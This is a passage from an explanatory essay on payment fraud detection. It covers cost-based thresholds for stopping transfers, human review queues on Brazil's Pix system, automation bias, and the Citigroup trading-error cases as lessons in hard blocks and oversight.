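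A marking can also trigger further automatic action. Banks have little time to examine an incoming transfer, so the central bank's guide recommends that they check their customers' markings periodically, perhaps monthly. Banks can then program their systems to block incoming money automatically for customers with many markings. A mistaken marking could therefore lead to holds on payments that would not otherwise look suspicious.

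A hold ends if nobody acts, but a marking stays for five years unless somebody cancels it. When a victim's bank asks for a refund, for example, the receiving bank blocks the money while it investigates. It must then release the money if the victim's bank doesn't request the return within 72 hours of the end of the investigation. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, a resolution of September 2026 wrote the five-year duration of markings into the rules. It also gave customers a procedure for contesting a marking, with a decision within seven days, which is a long wait for someone who receives wages through Pix.

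Holds and freezes can overlap. A bank that holds every payment a customer makes has in effect frozen the account. Brazil extended its 72-hour blocks on incoming payments from personal to business accounts in 2025, so a bank could have the same effect on a shop by blocking each payment it receives. A short freeze can also work like a hold, giving the bank time to find out more. If a thief has taken over an account, holding one transfer is not enough, because the thief can immediately try another.

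But even a short freeze affects payments that nobody suspects, so the bank should make it as narrow as the evidence allows. The imaginary bank could stop transfers to new recipients for two hours and leave card purchases and regular bills alone. It should also change what triggers the freeze. When a single transfer scores 0.98, it could refuse that transfer and freeze the account only if there is separate evidence that someone else controls it, such as a password change from an unknown device an hour earlier.

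## What errors cost and where to set the threshold

Whether 0.90 is a sensible threshold for refusing a payment depends on the costs of a false stop and a missed case. If a missed case costs far more than a false stop, a bank should refuse even some payments that are probably legitimate.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, h the cost of a false stop, and a the cost of a missed case. Stopping the payment is a mistake only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × h. The expected cost of letting it through is p × a. Stopping is cheaper when

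(1 − p) × h < p × a.

Adding p × h to both sides gives h < p × (h + a), so the bank should stop the payment when

p > h / (h + a).

The probability threshold for a stop depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed case to the cost of a false stop. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case costs nine times as much as a false stop, the threshold is 10%.

Elkan (2001) gives the classical statement of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His version has four costs, because correct decisions can cost or earn money too. Here h is how much worse it is to stop a legitimate payment than to release it, and a is how much worse it is to release a fraudulent payment than to stop it. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

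Both costs usually depend on the amount transferred. In their simulator of Brazil's Pix system, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that refusing a legitimate transfer does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount. The table uses this assumption and counts the full amount as the cost of a missed fraud. The fraud claims that Brazil's refund mechanism accepted in 2025 averaged R$1,975.

| Transfer | Cost of a false stop | Threshold |
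|---:|---:|---:|
| R$10 | R$50.20 | 83% |
| R$100 | R$52.00 | 34% |
| R$1,975 | R$89.50 | 4.3% |
| R$50,000 | R$1,050.00 | 2.1% |

A single threshold for all amounts would therefore be far too low for small transfers or far too high for large ones. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the harm of a false stop also grows with the amount. In Elkan's own example, which uses invented costs for card payments, the threshold also falls as the amount grows, from about 15% for a $100 purchase to about 4% for a $1,000 purchase.

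The formula can also be used to find the costs that an existing threshold implies. A bank that refuses payments only above a calibrated score of 0.90 behaves as if a false stop cost nine times as much as a missed case. For the €1,900 transfer in the earlier example, a false stop would have to cost €17,100. If that is unrealistically high, the bank should lower its threshold, unless it has a milder action for payments that score below 0.90.

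### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The usual milder action is a review. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. In the cost-based form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the classifier refers a case for review when the expected loss from the best automatic decision exceeds the cost of referral. If each error costs 1 and a referral costs 0.2, software should pass cases with less than a 20% probability of warranting action, act on those above 80%, and refer the rest.

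Which payments a bank should review depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, a the cost of releasing a fraudulent payment, h the cost of stopping a legitimate one, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing is cheaper than releasing if c < p × a, and cheaper than stopping if c < (1 − p) × h. The bank should therefore review payments whose probability of fraud lies between c / a and 1 − c / h.

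If a review costs R$10, then under the Brazilian cost assumptions a R$1,975 transfer is worth reviewing when its probability of fraud is between 0.5% and 89%. For a R$100 transfer, the range is 10% to 81%. A R$10 transfer is never worth reviewing, because the expected cost of the better automatic decision is at most R$8.34.

These ranges are wide because they assume that the analyst is always right. If the analyst instead recognises 70% of frauds and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate transfers, the range for the R$1,975 transfer shrinks to between 0.9% and 11%. Above 11%, the bank does better to refuse the transfer at once, because the analyst would let 30% of frauds through. The case for automatic action therefore depends on the accuracy of both the analysts and the detector.

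### Amazon's curved boundary

*FraudFox*, the Amazon system described earlier, decides whether an online order passes or goes to an investigator. Butler and colleagues derive the boundary between the two from the profit in each of four cases. The price of the order is v, the profit margin is m, and d is the share of the price that the merchant loses to fraud, usually 1 − m. An investigation costs c, plus f if the customer is honest, where f covers a coupon or lost future business.

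| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass | v × m | −v × d |
| Investigate | −c − f | −c |

If s is the probability of fraud, comparing the expected profits shows that the merchant should pass an order when

s < (c + f + v × m) / (v × (m + d) + f).

On a graph of probability against price, this boundary is a hyperbola that falls steeply at first and then levels off. For example, with an invented margin of 10%, investigation cost of $5 and friction cost of $20, the merchant should investigate a $50 order if the probability of fraud is above 43%, a $500 order above 14%, and a $5,000 order above 10.5%. Orders below about $5.60 always pass, because an investigation costs more than the merchant could lose.

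Butler and colleagues reject the simpler rule of multiplying the score by the price and investigating whenever the result is too high. With the same 14% boundary at $500, that rule would investigate a $5,000 order at a probability of 1.4%, so honest customers who buy expensive things would face constant delays.

However, the curve levels off only because of one entry in the table, which assigns no margin to an honest order that the merchant investigates, as if an investigation always ended the sale. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision. If investigators release honest orders and the sale goes ahead, that entry should be v × m − c − f, and the boundary becomes (c + f) / (v × d + f). The boundary is then about 5% at $500 and 0.6% at $5,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as the order value rises, so expensive orders would nearly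 always go to an investigator. The right curve depends on how many honest customers give up during an investigation, which a merchant can measure. Butler and colleagues say they simplified the actual system for the derivation.

Fraudsters can also exploit a fixed boundary by probing the system and placing orders just below the line. Butler and colleagues expect this, so *FraudFox* gives the most weight to cases near the boundary when it learns from new frauds. The paper reports a visible fall in losses at Amazon but gives no percentage.

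### A million transfers with 56 frauds

In 2025, about 56 of every million Pix transfers led to a fraud claim that the refund mechanism accepted. The true number of frauds is higher, since some victims never file a claim. In France, there were about 45 frauds per million credit transfers, calculated from figures in the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

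Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 56 frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate transfers. If the bank blocks everything the detector flags, it stops about 45 frauds and 1,000 legitimate transfers. Precision is about 4%, which means the bank blocks about 22 legitimate transfers for each fraud it stops.

Even with this many false stops, the detector may save money under the Brazilian cost assumptions. At R$1,975 each, the 45 frauds would have cost about R$88,000. If the wrongly stopped transfers are of average size for Pix, R$414, each false stop costs about R$58. The total is then R$58,000, and the detector saves R$30,000. But a detector that looks for unusually large amounts will tend to stop large legitimate transfers too. If these are as large as the frauds, the false stops cost R$89,500 and the saving disappears.

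Even if the total is positive, the threshold may be wrong. Precision is an average over all stopped transfers, but the formula applies to each one. Suppose the 500 most suspicious of the 1,045 stopped transfers include 40 frauds (8%), and the other 545 include five (0.9%). With a threshold of 4.3%, the bank should keep stopping the first group and release the second.

### When a review costs more than the payment

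Software agents that buy data and online services make payments so small that checking one can cost far more than the payment itself. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) built a fraud-detection benchmark for such agents, with synthetic traffic generated from price data and 1,068 real settlements. Both work at Gordon AI, and the benchmark tests their own open-source detectors. The median payment was $0.007, so a human review at an assumed $1 costs about 143 times as much as the payment.

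The detectors were set to flag at most about 10% of clean sessions (series of actions by one agent), and they flagged 6.5%. The first table shows what running this system on the test traffic would cost. Payments in that traffic totaled about $18.

| Cost of one review | Total cost | Cost as a multiple of all payments protected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.10 | $23.74 | 1.3 |
| $0.25 | $41.50 | 2.3 |
| $1.00 | $130.27 | 7.2 |
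| $5.00 | $603.73 | 33.3 |

Even at ten cents per review, the operator would pay more than the value of all the payments, including the legitimate ones. The true cost could be higher still. The differences between the rows imply about 118 reviews, which matches 6.5% of the 1,821 clean sessions, so the estimate appears to charge only for false alarms. Reviews of actual attacks would be extra. (Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and Paul put the cost at $1 per review at $138 instead of $130.27.)

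The second table keeps the review cost at $1 and varies the size of the payments.

| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of all payments protected |
|---:|---:|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near $0.05. Above roughly $0.50, most of the cost comes from fraud the detectors miss, and reviewing individual payments becomes affordable.

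For the smallest payments, Srivastava and Paul propose reviewing the agent once enough evidence has built up. Suppose a seller overcharges an agent by $0.0014 on each $0.007 payment. Catching one overcharge cannot justify a $1 review, but a review that prevents the next 1,000 saves $1.40. They do not specify how much evidence an operator should wait for. The $0.007 median is based on real payments by only six agents, one of which accounted for 81.6% of them.

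Loosening the threshold did not always help. Raising the limit on flagged clean sessions from 1% to 5% increased the share of attacks that the detectors caught from 26% to 44%. Raising it again to 10% allowed more false alarms but caught no more attacks, while a limit of 20% caught 69%.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula compares a probability with a threshold, so it fails if the score isn't a probability. *FraudFox* and the Brazilian simulator deal with very rare frauds, and developers often train a detector on data with a much higher share of fraud so that it has enough examples. The scores then reflect the share of fraud in the training data.

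Elkan derived a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of fraudulent to legitimate cases. Suppose half the training examples were frauds and the detector gives a transfer a score of 0.93, or odds of about 13 to 1. If only 56 in a million real transfers are fraudulent, the bank has to multiply these odds by 56/999,944. The corrected probability is about 0.07%, or one in 1,340. A bank that compared the raw score with the 4.3% threshold for a R$1,975 transfer would wrongly refuse it. The correction assumes that frauds and legitimate transfers each look the same in real traffic as in training.

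*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for referrals also stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. However, the estimates need to be accurate only near the thresholds. If software acts on every case above 80%, it treats a case at 88% the same as one at 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

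A bank can also find a threshold by trial, without calibrated scores. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, counts each missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. With calibrated probabilities, the formula would put the threshold at about 2%. *SecureBank* instead tried every score in a validation set as a threshold, chose the one with the lowest total cost, and then tested it on separate data. On the validation set, the chosen threshold caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. This method works only if real traffic resembles the validation set, and 98 frauds is a small number on which to base the choice. *SecureBank* acknowledges that the ratio of 50 is an experimental assumption.

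The best response to an uncertain score depends on the action it would trigger. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the threshold formula to security alerts, recommends escalating very uncertain alerts to analysts even if they fall slightly below the threshold. This is sensible when a person will look at the alert, but if the system would otherwise refuse a payment automatically, uncertainty is a reason to hold the payment instead.

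### Costs that are uncertain, add up or fall on others

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of h and a. For the R$1,975 transfer, halving h lowers the threshold from 4.3% to 2.2%, and doubling it raises the threshold to 8.3%. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001), a note announcing a paper with B. Zadrozny, Elkan points out that costs, like probabilities, can differ from case to case, so an organisation has to estimate both. A bank unsure of h can at least work out which decisions would change across a plausible range of values. For example, a R$1,975 transfer with a 20% probability of fraud is above all three thresholds.

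Adding up errors one by one also assumes they are independent. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), customers who experience more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa sells technology to reduce false declines, and customers with many declines may differ from others in other ways. But if the effect is real, the fourth false stop costs the bank more than the first, so h should depend on how often the bank has already stopped the customer.

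False alarms can also add up across detectors. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, seven detectors that each flagged 10% of clean traffic would together have sent 47% of it to review. If their false alarms had been independent, the figure would have been 52%, so they overlapped only a little more than they would by chance. An organisation that uses several detectors should set its limit on false alarms for the whole system, as Srivastava and Paul did.

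The most serious problem is that the organisation choosing the threshold may not pay the full cost of false stops. Suppose that wrongly refusing the €1,900 transfer costs the bank €50 in complaints and lost business. If the bank has to reimburse fraud victims in full, the best threshold for the bank is 2.6%. But if the customer also loses €2,000 because she misses out on the flat, the false stop costs €2,050 in total and the threshold should be 52%. A bank that does not reimburse victims has an incentive to set the threshold too high, because missed frauds cost it little.

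Linklaters' legal commentary *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* notes that payment firms have more reason to stop fraud as they take on more liability for compensating victims. The interest UK firms owe on delayed payments does little to discourage delays, since three days' interest on £2,000 at 5% a year is about 82p.

The UK government's appraisal of the power to delay payments did not put a monetary value on the harm of delaying legitimate ones. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, describes the calculation in its opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Treasury estimated benefits of £86.3 million for payment firms and £1.4 million for consumers. It discussed the harm of delaying legitimate payments and expected the legal conditions to keep the number of affected payments very small.

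With this omission, the estimated benefit rises with the number of alerts. The Treasury assumed that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would trigger a potential fraud alert, which gave firms an annual benefit of £3.0 million at the low end and £18.2 million at the high end. If false stops really cost nothing, a bank applying the threshold formula would stop every payment with any chance of being fraudulent.

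### Evidence on the cost of false stops

Most of the widely circulated figures on sales lost to false declines come from companies that sell ways to prevent false declines. Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025) reports a claim by Chargebacks911, which sells dispute and chargeback services, that fraud filters can block 75 times as much legitimate revenue as fraud. Finextra's *Mastercard goes into battle against false declines* cites an older estimate by the research firm Javelin that false declines totaled $118 billion a year, 13 times the losses from card fraud.

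These estimates differ too much to supply a value for h. PNC, an American bank, puts the global loss at $443 billion a year in *Payment optimization in the digital era*. A press release in The Green Sheet (2026) from BPC, a payment technology company, quotes a forecast of $297 billion by 2029. PNC's description of false declines includes refusals due to outdated card data or missing details, which are not errors by a fraud detector. A refused payment is also not always a lost sale, since the customer may use another card. PNC reports that about $81 billion of the $157 billion in American online sales at risk in 2023 would be lost permanently.

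*Declined card transactions* (2024), an article in a specialist journal, estimates that issuers in the European Economic Area and the UK decline 10% of domestic online card payments and 18% of cross-border ones. These declined payments are worth €60 billion a year, and the article's title puts the potential lost revenue at €15 billion. But the €60 billion includes payments that were correctly declined, so it is weak evidence of how often fraud detectors are wrong.

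A search found no central-bank or regulatory counts of wrongly refused payments, though some may exist. The French observatory does publish figures on what followed a strict automatic rule. Since June 2024, French issuers have had to reject card payments by telephone or mail that do not meet its security recommendations once a customer's purchases from one merchant exceed €500 in 24 hours, though some industries are exempt. In 2025, telephone and mail card payments fell by 21% but fraud on them fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. The observatory attributes the drop in payments to its security measures, including this limit. Some customers presumably switched to safer ways of paying, which was one of the aims, so the 21% does not measure lost sales.

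## Human review inside the loop: deadlines, queues and judgement

Organisations often try to make automatic action safer by adding a person, such as an analyst who checks each suspicious transfer before the bank refuses it. The analyst can correct the detector's mistakes only if she has time to look, knows something the detector does not, judges the case for herself, and has the power to stop or release the transfer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person overseeing an AI system needs power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Their list does not include time, which is often the first condition to fail in payments.

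### In, over and out of the loop

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC), distinguishes three roles for people. With a person in the loop, the software only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until the person acts. A person over the loop monitors the software and can take control if something unexpected happens. With the person out of the loop, the software has full control and nobody can override it.

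PDPC advises organisations to choose a person's role according to the probability and severity of harm. An online shop can recommend food to its customers without supervision, because a bad suggestion does little damage. PDPC also advises organisations to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could take part in practice. For instance, it considers a person in the loop unfeasible in high-speed trading. PDPC uses "on the loop" and "over the loop" as synonyms, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats them as separate arrangements.

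Human reviewers can move in and out of the loop within a day. On Pix, analysts are in the loop as long as they keep up with the held transfers. When they fall behind, holds expire and transfers settle without anyone deciding, even though the bank's written procedure still requires an analyst to review every alert.

### Time to decide

A missed deadline is costly on Pix because the money rarely comes back. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the official refund mechanism returned 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025. Another 52% was unrecoverable because the receiving account was empty, and 30% was still missing after partial refunds. In the Brazilian case mentioned earlier, criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The first mules forwarded the money in about the time it takes one bank to notify another.

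Rules requiring faster blocking took effect in February 2026, and the share of money recovered rose to 14% between February and April, although the mix of accepted claims changed at the same time. Since May, banks have also had to block accounts further down the chain. The simulation projects a recovery rate of about 24% under this rule, but the central bank has not yet published results. Even at that rate, banks would still have to stop most fraud before the transfer settles.

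*PixSim*, Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator, shows how this depends on the number of analysts. It simulates 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million transfers in 30 days, with fraud as frequent as in the accepted claims of 2025. A policy lets each transfer through, blocks it, or holds it for review. Analysts take the oldest case first and typically need six minutes per case. The standard set-up has six analysts, with more on duty at busy hours.

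The researchers compared four policies. The first lets every transfer through. A "budget threshold" sends high-scoring transfers to analysts, up to an hourly limit. A "capacity-aware" threshold raises the score needed for review as the queue gets longer. "Threshold plus block" keeps a fixed threshold for review and blocks the highest-scoring transfers without review. The table shows the share of victims' money lost under each policy.

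| Policy | Six analysts | Three analysts | Six analysts, shifts spread evenly over the day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Let everything through | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Budget threshold | 40.8% | 52.7% | 43.4% |
| Capacity-aware threshold | 22.1% | 31.4% | 26.7% |
| Threshold plus block | 12.1% | 32.0% | 27.1% |

With six analysts, threshold plus block is clearly the best, because software refuses the most suspicious transfers and leaves the analysts more time for the rest. With three analysts, it no longer beats the capacity-aware threshold, which sends fewer alerts when the queue is long. The fixed rule keeps sending alerts when nobody can review them, and 77% of its alerts expire, compared with 12% under the capacity-aware threshold.

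Losing even one analyst causes more alerts to expire. In a separate set of runs with different team sizes, 2% of the fixed rule's alerts expired with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. The alerts would keep about five analysts busy all the time, so a team of five has no slack for a busy half-hour. Three analysts should be able to review about 60% of the alerts, but they finish only 23%, probably because they take the oldest case first. In an overloaded queue, the oldest case is always close to its deadline, and the transfer may settle while the analyst is still reading.

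These runs also suggested that, with four analysts, the capacity-aware threshold might be better than the fixed rule. Zeimarani and colleagues set criteria for confirming this, then tested it on ten new simulated worlds and could not confirm it. The simulation therefore doesn't show at what team size a bank should switch policies.

Matching shifts to demand helps as much as hiring. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling more analysts at the hours with more transfers cut this to 2% and reduced the value lost from 27.1% to 12.1%, with the same total hours and the same detector.

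A surge in fraud has much the same effect as losing staff. When the researchers multiplied the number of frauds by five and left the team and policies unchanged, every policy that used analysts caught only 9% to 16% of the victims' money before settlement. A bank that staffs for an average week will therefore have too few analysts during a large attack.

The order of review matters outside payments too. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from May 2018 in its *Final Notice* (2024) fining part of the bank Citigroup. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff worked through the rejection alerts one after another, because the software did not rank them by size or urgency. They re-sent an order to buy two million shares but found the alert about the sale only after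 the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost US$2.7 million.

### When the detector is weak

*PixSim* also shows what happens when a poor detector is allowed to block transfers. The researchers added random noise to the detector's scores and measured its quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate transfer. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

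At an AUC of 0.82, threshold plus block still helped. It reduced losses from 78% to 57% of the money at stake, or to 61% if the harm of false stops is included. At an AUC of 0.70, it did far more harm than good, because so many transfers received the maximum score that the policy blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days, just under 2% of all transfers. The estimated harm was R$24 million, and the total cost was 7.8 times the amount fraudsters were trying to steal.

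A bank that tracked only its fraud losses would not notice the damage. The share of victims' money lost was 55% at an AUC of 0.70, slightly lower than the 57% at 0.82, because a policy that blocks indiscriminately also blocks some fraud. Human review didn't prevent the damage because the software refused these transfers without sending any to an analyst.

Policies that rely on analysts also fail. Once noise had pushed many scores to the maximum, the capacity-aware threshold could no longer rise above them, and it sent so many alerts to the queue that 99% of them expired. Zeimarani and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was the best choice with the weakest detector, although in their results the capacity-aware policy had a slightly lower total cost (75% of the money at stake, against 78%). The difference is small and comes from three runs.

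The simulation is better at comparing policies than at predicting losses. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions, because the researchers found no public data on either. Every bank in the simulation follows the same policy, so a bank that misses the first transfer can benefit when another bank stops a mule from forwarding the money. These later stops account for 23% of the victims' money under threshold plus block with six analysts. The more relevant figure for a single bank is the 56.5% that the policy caught before the victim's transfer settled, and even that may be optimistic, because simulated mules are easier to detect than real ones. The simulator also did not reproduce the higher recovery rate of early 2026, and the researchers did not optimise any of the policies. The result most likely to hold for a real bank is that the best rule depends on whether analysts can keep up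 with it.

### What the analyst knows

An analyst who looks only at the detector's data may add little. She helps mainly by finding out more, for example by calling the customer. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop 85% of frauds in which a thief has taken over an account, because an unfamiliar device gives the thief away. They assume only 55% for frauds in which a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because the fraudster may have told the customer what to say if the bank calls.

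Finding out more takes time, and most calls go to honest customers. With six analysts, only about 6% of the transfers that threshold plus block sends for review are payments by victims. Some of the others are mules' transfers, but most are presumably legitimate. An analyst who stops just 3% of legitimate transfers, as the simulation assumes, therefore makes many mistakes. Of the 404 legitimate transfers refused under threshold plus block in 20 days, analysts refused 361 and software refused 43. This shows that adding a person can increase the number of false stops, but the result depends on the assumed 3%, so a bank would have to measure its own analysts' error rate.

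Software can help reviewers find the relevant evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases about debt. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the reviewer must check that the creditor has met requirements such as proving that the debtor agreed to the debt. With an assistant that cited the relevant passages, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. A fraud analyst could benefit from a screen that shows the age of the receiving account and earlier reports about it, instead of only a score. The comparison is limited because the court reviewers had all their evidence in documents, while a fraud analyst may be dealing with a customer whom a scammer is coaching by phone.

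### Independent judgement

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An analyst makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, such as by refusing a legitimate transfer because it has a high score. She makes an error of omission if she misses a fraud because the detector did not flag it. In a review queue, most errors of omission are hidden from analysts, who never see the transfers that the detector lets through.

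To measure errors of commission, researchers can ask people for a judgement, show them the software's advice, and ask again. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, explains that the cases to look for are those where a correct first answer changes to a wrong one after wrong advice, which separates the effect of the advice from ordinary mistakes. The paper also notes that earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, so it is too early to blame short deadlines for it.

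Effort seems to affect whether reviewers correct a system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Banks can apply this when they design their software. If an analyst can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to release a payment, she will probably release too few payments.

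The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers have a reason to finish quickly. The studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. Fraud analysts are trained and do this work every day, which should protect them, but like the online workers they have a reason to finish quickly, because they are under pressure to close cases.

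Resisting the software's advice does not by itself improve decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people judged defendants' case files before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. If the detector is more accurate than the analyst, her corrections may introduce more errors than they remove.

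One remedy is to make analysts decide before they see the score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted designs that did not require it. The method is hard to use in full on a payment queue, because analysts know that the detector flagged every held transfer, even if the software hides the score. The bank could add some randomly chosen ordinary transfers, so that being in the queue is no longer a strong hint, but reviewing them would take time that analysts may not have.

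Showing reviewers the reasons for a score may not reduce their overreliance on it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, and they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer can easily check a reason such as "The recipient's account is nine days old", but a chart of the 40 features that contributed to the score is hard to check and may only make the score look more authoritative.

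### The power to stop: Citigroup's US$444 billion mistake

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order worth US$444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how people and software responded.

The trader did check the order, but a data feed was down. The trading software replaced the missing price with −1 and displayed the basket's value as −58,000,000, which, apart from the minus sign, was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. A person can't independently catch an error by checking it against information from the same broken source.

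The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were for hard blocks, limits that a trader could not override. The rest were for soft blocks. The software let the trader dismiss these all at once without reading them, and the trader did so. One of them was about the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the value.

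| Control | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks, such as US$50 million for each share | Yes | The trader dismissed them all together |
| Hard blocks of US$2 billion or 200 million units for each share | No | They cancelled 58 orders worth US$248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing a total of about US$196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | No, only a monitoring desk could release the orders | They suspended 242 orders worth US$163 billion |
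| Hard block on the total value of the basket | No | It did not exist in London |

Fourteen minutes after placing the order, the trader noticed the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled what was left. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth US$1.4 billion. A leading European share index had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting. The bank lost US$48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

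The hard blocks cancelled more than half of the order's value, while the warnings that the trader could dismiss stopped none of it. But the blocks were badly set. A limit of US$2 billion on each stock let through 291 orders worth almost US$200 billion in total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 the limit was US$4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added this block in London 11 days after the incident and reduced the limit on each stock to US$250 million.

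Earlier problems at the bank help explain why the trader did not read the warnings. In an incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had told the bank that these warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data. An internal audit that August had already found that managers did not monitor whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. When most warnings are false, people come to dismiss them routinely, as we would expect from the low precision of fraud alerts.

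People over the loop did no better. The staff who normally watched such orders were on leave. The colleagues covering for them were phoning around the bank to find out why the market was falling, and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team received only eight of 234 suspension alerts because its software filtered out the rest. It emailed the first team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

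Limits that nobody can override work well for errors in order size because absurd orders are so much larger than normal ones. A US$4 billion limit is almost 70 times the value of the intended trade, so it would seldom stop a genuine trade. Fraudulent transfers are rarely so easy to distinguish from genuine ones, because a €1,900 transfer to a fraudster may look exactly like a deposit on a flat. A bank can therefore set a hard block on the total value of transfers per hour, but it still needs a way to make exceptions for single transfers of ordinary size.

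A hard block also has to be outside the control of the people it restrains. On another Citigroup system, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. The traders did not know that they needed approval for these changes.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. He compared 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such systems, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who approves each decision. They also let agencies and software vendors shift the blame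 to that official when something goes wrong.

Green has made a similar point about companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments to the Financial Times about people who review bans on Gmail accounts. He said these reviewers have many cases and little time, and may not be good at making or judging such decisions in the first place.

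He proposes replacing this kind of oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

One reply is that nobody should expect a reviewer to make a system safe alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a wider risk management system, and as unable to deal with every risk. On this view, Citigroup's mistake was to rely on warnings without a hard block, and the answer is to add the block and keep the trader's confirmation. Green could accept this and still object that many organisations have only human oversight.

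Another reply is that reviewers' performance varies too much to generalise. Experts doing familiar work show less automation bias, and the court reviewers improved considerably with better tools. This is a good argument for redesigning the work, but an organisation that has never measured whether its own reviewers catch errors cannot rely on it.

Blame does not always fall on the person nearest to the decision. In the Citigroup case, the Prudential Regulation Authority called the trader's typing error the immediate cause but said that the bank's controls should have stopped the order, and the regulators fined the bank. That outcome depended on a long investigation by regulators who could demand records, which a customer whose account has been frozen by mistake cannot do.

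Green's public approval process suits government agencies better than banks, which cannot publish their fraud rules without helping fraudsters. His demand for evidence applies to both. A bank could put past cases with known outcomes into the queue and count how many its analysts get right. The share of decisions that analysts overturn is less useful, because if they agree with the detector 99% of the time, the detector may be excellent or the analysts may have stopped checking its decisions.

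### Language models as reviewers

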